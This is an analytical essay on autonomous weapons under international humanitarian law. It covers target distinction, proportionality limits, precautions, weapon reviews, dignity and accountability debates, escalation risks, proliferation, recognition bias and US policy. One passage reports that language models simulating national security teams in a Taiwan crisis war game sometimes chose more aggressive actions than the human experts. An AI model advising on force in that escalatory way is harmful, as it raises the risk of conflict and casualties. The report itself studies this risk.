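*Losing Humanity* argued that machines cannot judge a person's intentions and so could not tell soldiers from civilians, especially in wars where fighters wear no uniform.

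Schmitt and Thurnher reply that sensors can do much more than detect a human shape. They can measure an object's size and speed, record its sounds, intercept its communications and track it for a long time before an attack. They add that the law may not demand more of machines than of people. Pilots already fire missiles at aircraft too far away to see, without reading anyone's intentions. A closer look does not always prevent mistakes. In 1994 American pilots flew past two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi ones and shot them down.

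This reply works well for aircraft and vehicles, but less well for people, whose legal status can depend on their motives, which no sensor records. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base during a war. He is a lawful target for as long as he takes part in the hostilities if he steals them to help the enemy, but nobody may attack him if he steals them for personal gain. A soldier watching him may not know his motive either, but could challenge or arrest him.

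Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt. Schmitt and Thurnher think doubt should prevent an attack only if it would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. They suggest that a weapon could calculate doubt from its sensor data. A small body, possibly a child's, would lower the estimated probability that the person is a combatant, and firing a gun would raise it. Before launch, people would set the level of doubt above which the weapon would not attack, and they could set it higher for an active battlefield than for a quiet area.

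The difficulty is that the law does not specify a threshold. Sari finds that states have adopted different standards:

- Britain gives a person the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial".
- Norway permits an attack if the target is more likely than not to be lawful.
- France and Spain require reasonable certainty.
- The United States requires an honest belief, held in good faith, and rules out "mere speculation".

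Norway's standard is the easiest to express as a number because it requires a probability above 50% that the target is lawful. In the hypothetical countryside example from the discussion of false alarms, only 32% of flagged objects were lawful targets, so attacking an object only because it was flagged would break Norway's rule. In the busy waters of the same example, 84% were lawful targets, so the same attack would satisfy the rule.

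Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold of certainty, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and on how harmful a misidentification would be. That is sensible advice for a human commander, but someone has to program an autonomous weapon with a number or a formula before launch, and so has to decide in advance what the law leaves to the circumstances.

Wounded and surrendering soldiers raise a different problem, because a weapon may correctly identify them as enemy soldiers. Schmitt and Thurnher point out that the law already forbids attacking them, but this does not explain how a weapon would recognise that they are wounded or surrendering. The ICRC says the signs vary, and that a wounded soldier may lie unconscious, gesture incoherently in pain or crawl towards enemy lines for help.

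The law also forbids denying quarter, which means fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC says an army may violate this rule by using weapons that cannot recognise a clear surrender or a helpless soldier, especially in swarms or large numbers. The ICRC (2026) repeated the warning in a working paper for the CCW talks in August.

An artillery shell cannot recognise a surrender either, but this comparison supports the use of a weapon that makes one strike at an observed position much more than the use of a swarm that keeps searching the same ground. A shell lands where somebody aimed it, while a weapon that searches for individual soldiers may find a man wounded by an earlier strike and attack him because he still matches the target profile.

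### Proportionality: weighing harm in advance

*Losing Humanity* argued that weighing civilian harm against military advantage takes more than balancing numbers, and that nobody could program a robot to "duplicate the psychological processes in human judgment".

Schmitt and Thurnher separate estimating civilian harm from judging whether that harm would be excessive. They see no obstacle to a machine making the estimate. The US military already has a procedure that bases it on the weapon's precision and blast, the construction of nearby buildings and the probability that people are inside. The result determines how senior an officer must approve the attack, but the officer still has to judge whether the harm would be excessive.

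Military advantage is harder to calculate because it depends on the course of the war. Schmitt and Thurnher imagined an attack on a command centre that would kill five civilians. Destroying the centre is worth more early in a war than when the enemy is close to defeat, so the same five deaths could be proportionate early on and excessive later. They doubted that machines would soon make such assessments well on their own.

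They propose that people set a limit on civilian harm beforehand. A commander might decide that destroying a tank justifies a risk to at most one civilian, and the weapon would not attack if it estimated a greater risk. The limit must either be very low or adjustable as the situation changes. If even one civilian would be too many, the commander should not send a weapon with a fixed limit of one. They also expect that later systems could raise the limit by themselves, for example after finding a group of tanks instead of a single one.

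A low fixed limit is a reasonable answer to Human Rights Watch, because the weapon does not have to imitate a commander's judgement if the commander has already judged that every attack within the limit would be acceptable. If the limit is too cautious, the army passes up some lawful targets but does not harm more civilians. Letting a weapon raise its own limit is much riskier, because its errors can then harm more civilians. Either kind of limit is useful only if the weapon can estimate how many people are nearby, including those indoors.

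The ICRC is more sceptical, since it says whoever launches the weapon must be satisfied in advance that every possible strike would be lawful. That assessment must include foreseeable indirect harm, such as the effects of damaging infrastructure that a city depends on.

The number of strikes makes this more demanding. Suppose that each strike independently has a 99% chance of being proportionate. The chance that all *n* strikes are proportionate is:

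0.99ⁿ

This is 99% for one strike and about 82% for 20. A commander who would accept the risk of a single strike might reasonably refuse to launch a weapon that can make 20.

However, Schmitt and Thurnher note that if an attacker reasonably expects five civilian deaths and the attack causes 15, it is still lawful if five would not have been excessive. This rule should not protect a commander who launched a weapon without finding out what it might encounter, because that commander had no basis for expecting five deaths rather than 15.

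States also disagree about what to count as one attack. The ICRC accepts that if several weapons search for radars as part of an operation against an air-defence network, a commander may judge the value of each strike in light of the whole operation. If the strikes are unconnected, the commander must weigh each one separately. Otherwise, an army could justify a very harmful strike by averaging it with many harmless ones.

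### Precautions: who verifies the target and who cancels

Article 57 of the Protocol requires attackers to verify that a target is military. Sari asks what this duty means when a weapon selects the target.

Sari starts from how armed forces select targets. In NATO's procedure, staff propose targets, investigate them, check the intelligence, confirm that each target is lawful, rank them and seek a commander's approval. Staff therefore narrow a list gradually rather than make a single choice. Since people do most of this before launch, Sari concludes that selection is not fully automatic even with an autonomous weapon.

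He then divides verification into four tasks and examines who performs them, using as examples the Harpy and his imagined group-search weapon, which is modelled on the camera-guided SPICE-250.

| Task | Harpy | Weapon modelled on the SPICE-250 |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Staff before launch, then the weapon's radio receiver | Staff before launch, then the weapon's camera |
| Assess its reliability | The weapon, using a level of certainty that people set | The weapon, using a level of certainty that people set |
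| Decide what is legally a target | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the weapon changes its own target profiles |
| Confirm that this object is one | The weapon, from the radar signal itself | The weapon, from learned visual features that may be an imperfect guide |

The last task matters because the duty to verify applies to the particular thing under attack, and showing that the area may contain lawful targets is not enough. Sari cites the war crimes case over the shelling of Dubrovnik's Old Town in Croatia. The defence suggested that enemy forces might have been inside the walls, but the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none.

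This is why Sari thinks that verification continues after launch. The proportionality rule applies to an attack on a specific military target, so he argues that nobody can complete that assessment either until the weapon has chosen one. The same goes for the duty to choose, among targets offering a similar advantage, the one least dangerous to civilians.

Sari describes what happens during such an attack more accurately than the ICRC, which wants people to make all these assessments before they activate the weapon. His analysis also makes the machine's reliability part of the legal question. But the ICRC's approach gives clearer guidance to the person about to launch, who cannot supervise the machine's later checks and can only decide whether to allow them. The two approaches lead to nearly the same result when everything the weapon could find is a lawful target, but they diverge when it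 might find something that nobody considered.

The duties to verify targets and to cancel unlawful attacks require only what is "feasible", which means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones. When states negotiated the Protocol in the 1970s, they rejected a duty to "ensure" correct identification because Britain and others considered it unrealistic.

This creates a loophole. If a weapon has no radio link, nobody can cancel the attack, so an army could claim that it did everything feasible. The ICRC's argument that an attacker may have to choose another weapon closes the loophole. Schmitt and Thurnher similarly say the law forbids using an autonomous weapon that would probably harm more civilians than a human-controlled one, if the human-controlled weapon is equally likely to succeed and puts its operator at no significant risk.

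They would also require an army to use every available sensor that helps identify the target. If the army can spare a surveillance drone to locate enemy forces first, it should send one. The ICRC adds that a self-destruct mechanism or a sophisticated fuse does not by itself fulfil the duty to take precautions.

Schmitt and Thurnher use the choice-of-weapon rule to argue against a ban. An autonomous weapon might have better sensors than a crewed aircraft, or carry non-lethal munitions that the aircraft lacks. If states banned the weapon, an army could lawfully use the aircraft and harm more people. This is a fair objection to banning every autonomous weapon, but it depends on the weapon causing less harm in practice, and there is little public evidence of that yet. Their exception for risk to the operator is also broad, since flying or walking into combat nearly always involves significant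 risk. The exception matters less when the operator can control an armed drone from far away.

### A radar in the desert and armed men in a town

The answers depend heavily on the target and the place, as specific cases show. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, built a field manual around such scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. In each of the two invented cases here, a commander launches a weapon that will operate for half an hour and that nobody can recall.

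In the desert scenario, the weapon hunts air-defence radars in an area that surveillance aircraft have just searched. Distinction is fairly easy because such a radar is military by nature and the weapon can identify it by its signal. Staff must check that no airport or weather station in the area transmits a similar signal. The weapon cannot tell whether the radar's crew wants to surrender, but if it works like the Harpy, the crew can make it break off its attack by switching off the radar.

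The commander can also weigh the harm in advance. Suppose she assumes, pessimistically, that a family of five is beside one radar in every hundred and that a strike there would kill them all. The expected harm is one death for every 20 strikes, which she can compare with the value of opening the airspace to her aircraft. As a precaution, she can keep the search area small and use recent intelligence. A crewed aircraft could do the same job, but the radars would help the enemy shoot it down, so the law probably does not require her to send one.

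In one scenario, an autonomous weapon is used in a town where fighting continues and many residents have stayed. Its target profile is a person carrying a gun. That includes enemy soldiers, but also armed civilians and soldiers too badly wounded to fight, so a visible gun does not show whether the law protects the person carrying it.

The harm to civilians is also very hard to weigh against the military advantage beforehand. One armed man may be a sniper who is holding up a battalion and another a sentry at an empty warehouse, so the advantage of killing them differs greatly. The number of bystanders changes by the minute. The only safe limit would be no civilians nearby, and the weapon would have to detect any who were behind walls. As a precaution, an operator could use a drone to watch each man before attacking, unless jamming prevented it.

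When troops are policing a town rather than fighting in it, human rights law permits force only as a last resort and when absolutely necessary. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks autonomous weapons aimed at people would probably violate those rules.

Swapping the targets separates the effects of target and place.

| Target | In an empty desert | In a town |
|---|---|---|
| Radars | Probably lawful, within tight limits | Still recognisable, but the harm to people in nearby buildings is hard to judge in advance |
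| Armed men | Little danger to civilians, but the weapon may attack the wounded or surrendering | Very hard to reconcile with any of the three rules |

Using these weapons in a desert removes most of the proportionality problem, but it does not protect wounded soldiers, who may be there too. Schmitt and Thurnher's argument from empty places is therefore strong when the targets are tanks, ships and radars, but incomplete when they are people.

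On weapons for urban use, they are closer to the ICRC than their opposition to a ban suggests. They write that an anti-personnel weapon designed for cities is unlawful in itself unless it can distinguish civilians from combatants. They disagree with the ICRC about whether a machine could ever do this. The ICRC thinks that only people can reliably assess the context, while they expected artificial intelligence to improve greatly, as it has. Better software weakens the ICRC's argument, but only where the weapon's sensors can detect the facts on which the judgment depends.

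### The review of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol requires any state that studies, develops, buys or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. The United States never joined the Protocol, but its army has a regulation on legal reviews of weapons.

Reviewing a rifle is fairly simple. The reviewers examine what it does to a body and how accurately it fires, and the same model will behave in much the same way 20 years later. The ICRC says reviewers of an autonomous weapon must be able to understand and predict what it will select as a target in the conditions where the army expects to use it. Reviewers who studied its use against radars in a desert would learn little about how it would behave in a town.

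Legal review is harder when a weapon keeps changing. The ICRC says a state must review a weapon again if a modification alters its function or effects, including changes that machine learning makes to how the weapon selects or attacks targets. An army that updates one weapon's target-recognition software every week could therefore need 52 reviews a year. If 100 copies of the weapon each learned separately from their own missions and changed weekly, the army could have 5,200 versions to review each year and might not know how they differed.

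Updates and learning in the field both make the review harder. An army can test an update before installing it, which mainly takes time and staff. The pressure to skip the tests will be strong in wartime, when the enemy changes its equipment and an old target profile stops working. But if a weapon changes its own behaviour during an attack, no reviewer can examine the new version before it strikes. Sari adds that a system which adjusts its own target profiles or its required level of certainty may be making a new decision about what is lawful instead of applying a human one.

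The simplest remedy is to let the software learn only before deployment, then freeze it, and test and review that version. The weapon loses some ability to adapt, but reviewers can examine the same version that soldiers will use. A frozen neural network is still hard to explain, and tests cannot cover every scene it will encounter.

The ICRC considers legal reviews essential but insufficient, because states disagree about what existing law requires of these weapons. Careful reviewers in two countries could get the same test results for a weapon and reach opposite conclusions about whether it is lawful. A treaty with specific limits would reduce that disagreement. Schmitt and Thurnher think critics underestimate how much existing law restricts such weapons.

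### People remain bound

Both sides agree that the law of war places duties on people, who cannot escape them by delegating tasks to a machine. The ICRC says that human commanders and combatants must determine whether their attacks are lawful and remain accountable for that decision. Schmitt and Thurnher write that the people who program a weapon's limits, launch it or adjust it remotely "remain fully responsible" for obeying the proportionality rule.

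It is less clear who must take precautions. During the negotiations on the Protocol, Switzerland and Austria argued that "those who plan or decide upon an attack" could realistically mean only senior commanders. Britain's military manual now extends the duty to a single soldier if he has some discretion in how to carry out the attack, and Sari reports that this broader view is dominant. Under that view, the duty would cover the staff who choose an autonomous weapon's search area and anyone who can refuse to launch it. If they cannot tell whether the weapon would attack lawfully in that area, they must not launch it.

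## Dignity, responsibility, escalation and spread

Many critics would oppose an autonomous weapon even if it obeyed the rules of targeting as well as a good soldier does. They object to the way it would kill people, and they doubt that courts could fairly punish anyone for its mistakes. They also fear that opposing machines could turn an incident into a war, and that armed groups and repressive police forces would acquire the weapons.

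### Killing people because they match a profile

The dignity objection concerns the process that leads to a death. Article 36 distinguishes targeting the wrong people from "targeting people wrongly", which can happen even when the victim is an enemy soldier. Someone with an enemy in his sights may decide not to shoot, even when the law would let him. An army that sends out a weapon with a target profile for enemy soldiers gives up that choice in advance for everyone who fits the profile. Article 36 argues that people who decide on an attack have a duty to keep exercising this discretion and may not use an algorithm to bind themselves beforehand.

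Human Rights Watch, a founder of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, argues in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that the dignity objection would hold even if the weapons never made an error. It says a machine cannot understand what a life is worth and feels no compassion. The machine also reduces people to data such as weight, heat or sound, which campaigners call "digital dehumanization".

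Christof Heyns, the UN expert on unlawful killings, wrote in 2013 that a human being should make the decision to kill and bear the burden of each death. There is some evidence that people do bear it, even from far away. Horowitz (2016), in *The Ethics & Morality of Robotic Warfare*, cites research that found post-traumatic stress about as often in drone pilots as in pilots of crewed aircraft. But an officer who launches an autonomous weapon to search an area may never learn whom it killed.

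The usual reply is that armies have long killed people without considering them as individuals. Horowitz mentions the first day of the Battle of the Somme, when Britain suffered nearly 60,000 casualties, and the firebombing of Tokyo. He asks why an instant death from a machine's bullet is worse than burning alive. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and security, raises the question of whether infantrymen killed by machine guns in the First World War died with any more dignity. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* suggests that autonomous weapons might be preferable if they made killing more humane. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, treats dignity arguments as claims to moral rights that the law of war does not give combatants.

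These replies work well against the complaint that nobody considered the victim as an individual. A gun crew shelling a trench may see only coordinates, so the same complaint would condemn artillery. Article 36's point about discretion holds up better. The officer who orders the shelling knows something about the trench that morning and can hold fire if the men in it seem ready to surrender. Once a weapon is searching for soldiers by itself, nobody can make that choice about the ones it finds. This is a difference of degree, because nobody can recall a shell either, but a search can last for hours. Even if soldiers have no legal right to mercy, armies can have good reason to preserve the opportunity to show it.

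Horowitz also imagines software that plans a whole battle, which human soldiers then fight. People would carry out every killing, but a machine would have made the decision that led to them all. As campaigners usually put it, the dignity objection applies to a drone that hunts insurgents, but it hardly applies to the planning software, even though the software might cause many more deaths.

### Why campaigners want to ban weapons that target people

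The dignity objection helps explain why campaigners distinguish weapons that target people from those that target objects. A weapon that hunts radars may kill the crew, but its designers did not program it to recognize people as targets. Human Rights Watch wants a treaty that would ban autonomous weapons that target people or operate without meaningful human control, and regulate all others. States have not agreed to such a treaty.

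Article 36 points to precedents for the distinction in the rules on exploding bullets, blinding lasers, incendiary weapons and anti-personnel mines, all of which treat use against people as a special case. It also cites a 2019 position paper in which the German army raised particular concerns about autonomous weapons intended mainly for use against people.

Such a ban would limit armed forces relatively little, because it would still allow the weapons with the strongest military case, such as those that attack missiles and radars. Deveraux, who wants the US military to use autonomous weapons, accepts that its policy could forbid aiming them at people or at wheeled vehicles that resemble civilian ones. He is less keen on a short list of permitted targets, which he thinks would make the weapons less useful.

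Weapons that target people are hard to separate from weapons that target objects. A weapon that targets trucks will kill drivers, and Article 36 itself says that a ban on targeting people would not be enough. A software update could also add people to the target profile of a drone built to attack vehicles, and an inspector would not see the change. Dignity alone would be a weak basis for the ban. But machines also have the most trouble recognising protected people, such as wounded or surrendering soldiers, and the two arguments together make a fairly strong case.

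### Machines that feel no fear or revenge

The roboticist Ronald Arkin sees a machine's lack of feeling as a possible advantage. In Horowitz's summary of this view, soldiers sometimes kill unlawfully out of rage, vengefulness or fatigue, and a machine, which does not get angry or tired, might commit fewer such crimes. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting suggested that a machine could also have waited in the 2004 battle of Fallujah, where US Marines had to tell civilians from fighters in a split second.

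Human Rights Watch concedes that machines would not act out of fear or anger, but argues that they would also lack the compassion that protects civilians. It cites a retired US Army Ranger who studied killing in combat and found that most men have an intense resistance to it. Human emotion can cause unlawful killings or prevent them, and nobody has measured which effect is larger.

The direct evidence for Arkin's case is thin. Horowitz wrote in 2016 that convincing evidence was hard to gather because autonomous weapons mostly did not exist. Armed forces have since reportedly used some, but no public study compares the weapons' record with that of soldiers. Supporters can show that people commit war crimes, but this does not prove that machines would do better.

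Removing emotion would also leave other causes of harm in place, such as misidentification. A Patriot computer, for example, classified a British Tornado as a missile. Autonomous weapons would also lack the conscience that leads some soldiers to refuse an order to shoot prisoners. A machine would refuse only if someone had programmed it to, and the person giving the order might control the programming.

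Article 36 dismisses Arkin's proposed "ethical governor", software meant to block unlawful attacks, as an imaginary technical fix. That seems too sweeping, since some limits are easy to program, such as a ban on firing near a marked hospital. The humanitarian case for autonomous weapons is plausible for narrow tasks like that one, but unproven as a general claim about war.

### Who answers for an unlawful killing

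Suppose an autonomous weapon mistakes a group of farmers for soldiers and kills them, though nobody intended this. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) argues that nearly everyone a court might blame would escape liability.

An autonomous weapon cannot be guilty of a crime, because a crime requires a state of mind as well as an act. The commander would be directly responsible only for deploying the weapon intending to commit a crime. Programmers and manufacturers rarely intend or foresee a particular killing.

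That leaves command responsibility, the doctrine that makes commanders criminally liable if they fail to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. Human Rights Watch finds four obstacles to applying it:

1. A subordinate must have committed a crime, which a machine cannot do.
2. The commander must have known about the crime or had reason to know.
3. The commander must have failed to prevent or punish it. Nobody can punish a machine, and it may act too fast for anyone to stop it.
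4. The commander must have had effective control, which may disappear along with the radio link.

Victims would also find it hard to sue for compensation. In the United States, the military is immune from lawsuits over its wartime combat activities and over acts in foreign countries. Contractors are immune if they built the weapon to the government's specifications and did not deliberately mislead the government.

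Horowitz reports the main reply, that this analysis treats the weapon as an agent when it is a tool. No court asks whether a bomb committed a crime. The person who launches a weapon must make sure, as far as anyone can predict, that it will behave properly. This view removes the first obstacle and the problem of punishing a machine. Human Rights Watch answers that treating the weapon as a tool makes no difference, because an operator who did not foresee the deaths still lacked the intent the crime requires.

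Human Rights Watch is right about intent, but the same difficulty arises with ordinary weapons. An officer who sends any weapon to kill civilians is guilty. If nobody could have foreseen the deaths, it would be unfair to convict anyone. The troubling cases lie in between, where someone was careless. International criminal law deals badly with carelessness whatever the weapon. Horowitz notes that nobody was personally held to account for a Patriot shootdown in 2003. The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus reviews the arguments about responsibility, dignity and human agency, and likewise concludes that some of them do not distinguish autonomous weapons from established ones.

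Autonomous weapons would still widen the responsibility gap, because more people would contribute to each decision, and programmers and operators could blame one another. Horowitz expects the problem to be small for a munition like the Harpy, larger for an aircraft that chooses among many targets, and most serious for software that plans operations.

Machines could make blame easier to assign in one respect. Human Rights Watch asks whether an unlawful act by one robot would put commanders on notice about others of the same model. It should if the robots run the same software, because they are likely to share the fault. Commanders can infer much less about other soldiers from one soldier's crime. But a commander can learn from a mistake only if somebody recorded it, and a weapon out of contact may leave no record.

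States are also responsible, separately from individuals. Additional Protocol I makes a state responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces, and liable to pay compensation where the case demands it. A government that launched an autonomous weapon could not escape responsibility by blaming the software, and a claimant would not have to prove that any one officer had a guilty mind. This closes much of the responsibility gap in law, but somebody has to bring the claim, and a powerful state may refuse to pay.

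Human Rights Watch argues that no-fault compensation is not accountability, because it neither condemns anyone nor deters future harm. The point about condemnation is fair, but the one about deterrence is weaker, because a government that had to pay for every mistake would have a reason to withdraw an unreliable weapon.

### Deveraux's four pillars

Deveraux approaches responsibility by asking what an army should require before anyone launches a weapon. He proposes four "pillars" for American policy.

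| Pillar | What Deveraux proposes | How it could help to assign responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Certification | Classroom training and graded simulated missions, leading to a formal qualification | A certified officer could not easily plead ignorance of the weapon's limits |
| Authority | Rules on who may launch, from battalions for less controversial weapons up to divisions or joint task forces for those sent deep into enemy territory | It would be clear who made the decision |
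| Restrictions | Limits on targets and places, and a checklist covering flight paths, search areas and time without human contact | Investigators could compare the decision with a written standard |
| Accountability | Investigations by people with technical expertise, and reports to everyone who develops or uses the weapon | Investigators could find the cause and warn other units |

The first three pillars address much of Human Rights Watch's complaint about knowledge and control. If a trained officer signs a plan that names the area, the targets and the time limit, a court can examine the plan. The army could no longer treat an attack outside those limits as nobody's decision.

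Deveraux intends the fourth pillar to help the military learn from accidents, which he considers inevitable. He writes that a commander or operator need not lose their job over an unintended attack. Human Rights Watch instead wants punishment that deters others and gives victims some justice. These aims conflict because people report mistakes less freely when they expect punishment. An army could reduce the conflict by keeping its safety inquiries separate from disciplinary ones.

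More seriously, Deveraux counts planning by a certified staff as sufficient human judgement, so a commander could defend a disastrous launch by producing a completed checklist. The pillars would improve accountability only if someone outside the unit also judged whether the plan was good.

### How machines could escalate a crisis

In 2010 American share prices plunged within minutes as trading programs reacted to one another. Small Wars Journal warns of a similar "flash crash" on the battlefield, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes a literature on the risk of "flash wars".

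Autonomous weapons can escalate a conflict even when they follow their instructions. Suppose two countries' uncrewed boats are patrolling the same waters, and one misreads a sharp turn as the start of an attack and fires. The other side's boats return fire, as programmed, and the first side's remaining boats respond to what is now a genuine attack. This all happens before the supervisors have worked out what the first shot was.

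The number of responses that fit into the time a person needs to intervene is:

responses = human reaction time ÷ machine response time

If each system takes half a second to respond and a supervisor needs 10 seconds to understand the situation and stop it, the systems can respond 20 times in total before the supervisor stops them. If each response is 10% stronger than the shot before it, the final one is about 6.7 times as strong as the opening shot (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7).

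These invented figures describe something close to the worst case. Weapons take time to reach their targets, whereas orders to trade shares arrive almost instantly. A drone flying at 50 metres a second needs 20 seconds to cover a kilometre, so a supervisor has time to step in if each side waits to be hit before responding. The danger is greatest when systems respond to a launch or a threatening movement instead. Commanders can also cap the number of attacks a system may make without new permission, much as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast.

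### What war games have found

The evidence about escalation comes mainly from war games, in which people play out an imaginary crisis. RAND, an American research organisation, ran one in which the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance a regionally dominant China, and all sides had autonomous systems. Yuna Wong, the study's lead author, said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the fighting escalated until people died, and that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". Her team had wondered whether robots might simply destroy each other while nobody cared.

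RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* reports that the speed of the autonomous systems in its game led to escalation the players had not intended. Players also signaled resolve by changing how much autonomy their systems had. This is worrying because a government could give machines more freedom when it most needs control. RAND added that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm a crisis. It called the study exploratory, and a single game can show how a crisis might escalate but not how likely that is.

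A larger experiment tested how people respond after an autonomous weapon makes a mistake. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024), in *Human vs. Machine*, divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams, each of which advised the American president in an imaginary crisis near Taiwan. A US aircraft carrier group faced many small Chinese militia boats. The teams first recommended rules for using a new AI weapon. Some learned that the weapon was accurate and others that it was not, and the training of its crew varied in the same way. In the second round, every team learned that the president had used the weapon and that a misfire had caused casualties among the Chinese militia. China then tried either to escalate or to keep things as they were.

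China's behaviour affected the teams' choices, but the weapon's accuracy and the crew's training had no detectable effect. It is uncomfortable that experts gave much the same advice whether or not the weapon was reliable, though with only about 24 teams on each side of a comparison, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. The result for China is more encouraging because it suggests that a government can still influence what happens after an accident, provided people make the next decision. The game did not include cases where machines fire back at machines.

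Lamparth and colleagues also used three OpenAI language models to simulate the human teams, though all three are now well behind the best systems. The models and the people chose actions at similar rates for between 9 and 16 of the 21 options, but the models' choices could be more aggressive. That is a reason to test any software that advises commanders, but it has little bearing on weapons that recognise targets.

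The Hoover Institution at Stanford and the Center for a New American Security, a Washington research institute, ran a third game, set in a South China Sea crisis around 2030 in which China and the United States both had large uncrewed fleets. According to Breaking Defense's *Avoiding accidental armageddon*, the participants concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt safety rules for these vehicles even if China refused. Existing rules at sea require things an uncrewed boat cannot provide, such as a constant lookout. Publishing new rules would at least make one side's vehicles easier to predict.

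### Whether uncrewed weapons calm a crisis

The main reply to these fears is that taking soldiers out of danger reduces the pressure to shoot. A captain who may lose 300 sailors has a strong reason to fire early, but if the boat is empty, its owner can risk waiting to find out what is happening.

Two incidents that Breaking Defense mentions support this a little. In 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American spy plane. The Chinese pilot died, and China detained the American crew on Hainan Island. In 2023 Russian pilots forced an American drone to crash into the Black Sea, and there was no crew to mourn, rescue or negotiate for. Neither incident led to war. Humans controlled both American aircraft, so the comparison is about crews rather than autonomy.

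This advantage has a drawback. If leaders expect to lose only machines, they may be readier to start a fight, and Human Rights Watch worries that civilians would then bear more of the danger. In RAND's game, uncrewed forces also seemed less effective than crewed ones at deterring an opponent. The calming effect is most plausible when machines meet far from people and are set to wait before firing. An autonomous weapon set to return fire at once removes the extra time that an empty boat would have provided.

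### How far the weapons have spread

Autonomous weapons were once too expensive to spread widely. In the 1980s the US Navy had a version of the Tomahawk missile that could search for a ship beyond the horizon, but never used it against an enemy. Deveraux explains that commanders were reluctant to waste such costly weapons without a clear target, and that the target-recognition software was crude. He thinks AI and the mass production of small drones have overcome both problems.

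Grey and Segerie (2025) argue more broadly in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that AI removes bottlenecks, so one motivated person might do what once required a team. The hardest part of developing an autonomous weapon is making it tell lawful targets from everyone else. A group that does not care whom it kills can skip that part, so it is reasonable to fear that such a group could use these weapons. But it already has simpler ways to kill, including drones that a person steers.

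Campaigners sometimes mention remotely controlled drones and autonomous weapons together, so it helps to separate what has happened from what they expect.

| Fear | What has happened | What remains a forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Governments at war use autonomous weapons carelessly | Drones that Ukrainian investigators believe nobody was controlling have hit Zaporizhzhia | Routine use in cities by many armies |
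| The weapons reach civil wars | Turkish Kargu-2 drones appeared in Libya despite a UN arms embargo, though nobody has shown that they chose their own targets there | Use by rebels without a state supplier |
| Armed groups and criminals build or buy them | Non-state groups already have drones | Attacks in which the drones select the victims |
| Police use them against protesters | Authorities have flown surveillance drones over protests in France, Hong Kong and the Occupied Palestinian Territory | Armed drones that decide when to use force |

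In April 2025 Human Rights Watch (2025) also cited drone attacks that killed civilians in Burkina Faso and Ethiopia, but wrote that humans still made the final decisions on specific attacks. By November 2026 Human Rights Watch (2026), Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots were jointly warning of growing reports that autonomous weapons were already being tested and deployed. The best-known reports from between those dates concern Russia and Ukraine. They make the first row of the table much more worrying, but they are only indirect evidence about criminals or police.

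### Police and protesters

Police use would raise further problems, because police may use lethal force only as a last resort. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine could not talk a frightened or angry person into calming down, and that it might misjudge protesters who wear helmets and gas masks or carry mock weapons. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil rights, has said that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons against an assembly.

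Such weapons could discourage protest even if they never fired. They would also remove a check on rulers, who now depend on police and soldiers being willing to shoot at their own people. Remote control already weakens that check, because a few loyal operators can do the work of many officers, but full autonomy would weaken it further. This forecast is more about governments than technology, and it is most credible where police already use lethal force freely.

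### Bias in recognising people

Software can make more mistakes about some groups of people than others. Human Rights Watch cites a study of three commercial programs that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. The programs were wrong about light-skinned men at most 0.8% of the time, but one was wrong about darker-skinned women more than 20% of the time and the other two more than 34%. These figures don't measure how often a weapon would attack the wrong person, because guessing gender is a different task, but they show that software can be accurate for one group and still have a high error rate for another.

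Other groups are at risk because of how they move or what they carry. Human Rights Watch describes a test in which an AI model would have used force against someone travelling backwards in a wheelchair, because it predicted that the wheelchair would go forwards. More training data only increased the model's confidence in the wrong prediction. A weapon might also mistake a metal cane for a gun. Young men are at risk because a program trained on military records could learn to treat being male as a sign of being a fighter.

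A small difference in error rates can shift much of the danger onto a minority. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 civilians, 900 belong to one ethnic group and 100 to another. A weapon's software wrongly flags 0.5% of the first group and 2% of the second, or on average 4.5 people and 2 people. The minority makes up 10% of the town but about 31% of those wrongly flagged. The overall false-alarm rate is 0.65%, and a manufacturer that published only that figure would conceal the disparity.

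People are also biased, and critics of American drone strikes have accused the military of treating men of fighting age as targets too readily. Software has the advantage that testers can measure its errors for each group before anyone uses it. However, they would need many images of the people most at risk, and Human Rights Watch points out that collecting them could put already marginalised groups under more surveillance.

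## What governments and companies have decided about human control

The United States has had a written policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, since 2012. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to rewrite it, and a Senate committee drafted its own rules. The AI company Anthropic also sued the government in a dispute over whether the military could use its software in fully autonomous weapons. Diplomats meanwhile argued over a treaty. None of this has yet produced a binding rule requiring a person to approve every attack.

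### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Under the directive, designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must make sure that the people who command and operate them can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. According to a summary by the U.S. Department of Defense, people who authorise, direct or operate these weapons must also act with appropriate care and follow the law of war, treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement. The weapons must have proved reliable and effective under realistic conditions, and any use of AI must fit the Department's ethical principles.

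Senior officials must also review some autonomous weapons, once before formal development and again before fielding. The 2023 version of the directive clarified which weapons need this review. An official quoted by DoD ManTech, the Pentagon's manufacturing technology programme, called that update "a clarification, not a major change".

The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon or require a human in the loop. How much judgement is "appropriate" depends on the weapon and its use. It may be enough for a ship's captain to decide when to switch on a gun that defends against missiles, or for an officer to choose the area and time limit for a drone that hunts radars. This flexibility lets one policy cover very different weapons, but makes it hard for an outsider to tell whether a particular weapon complies.

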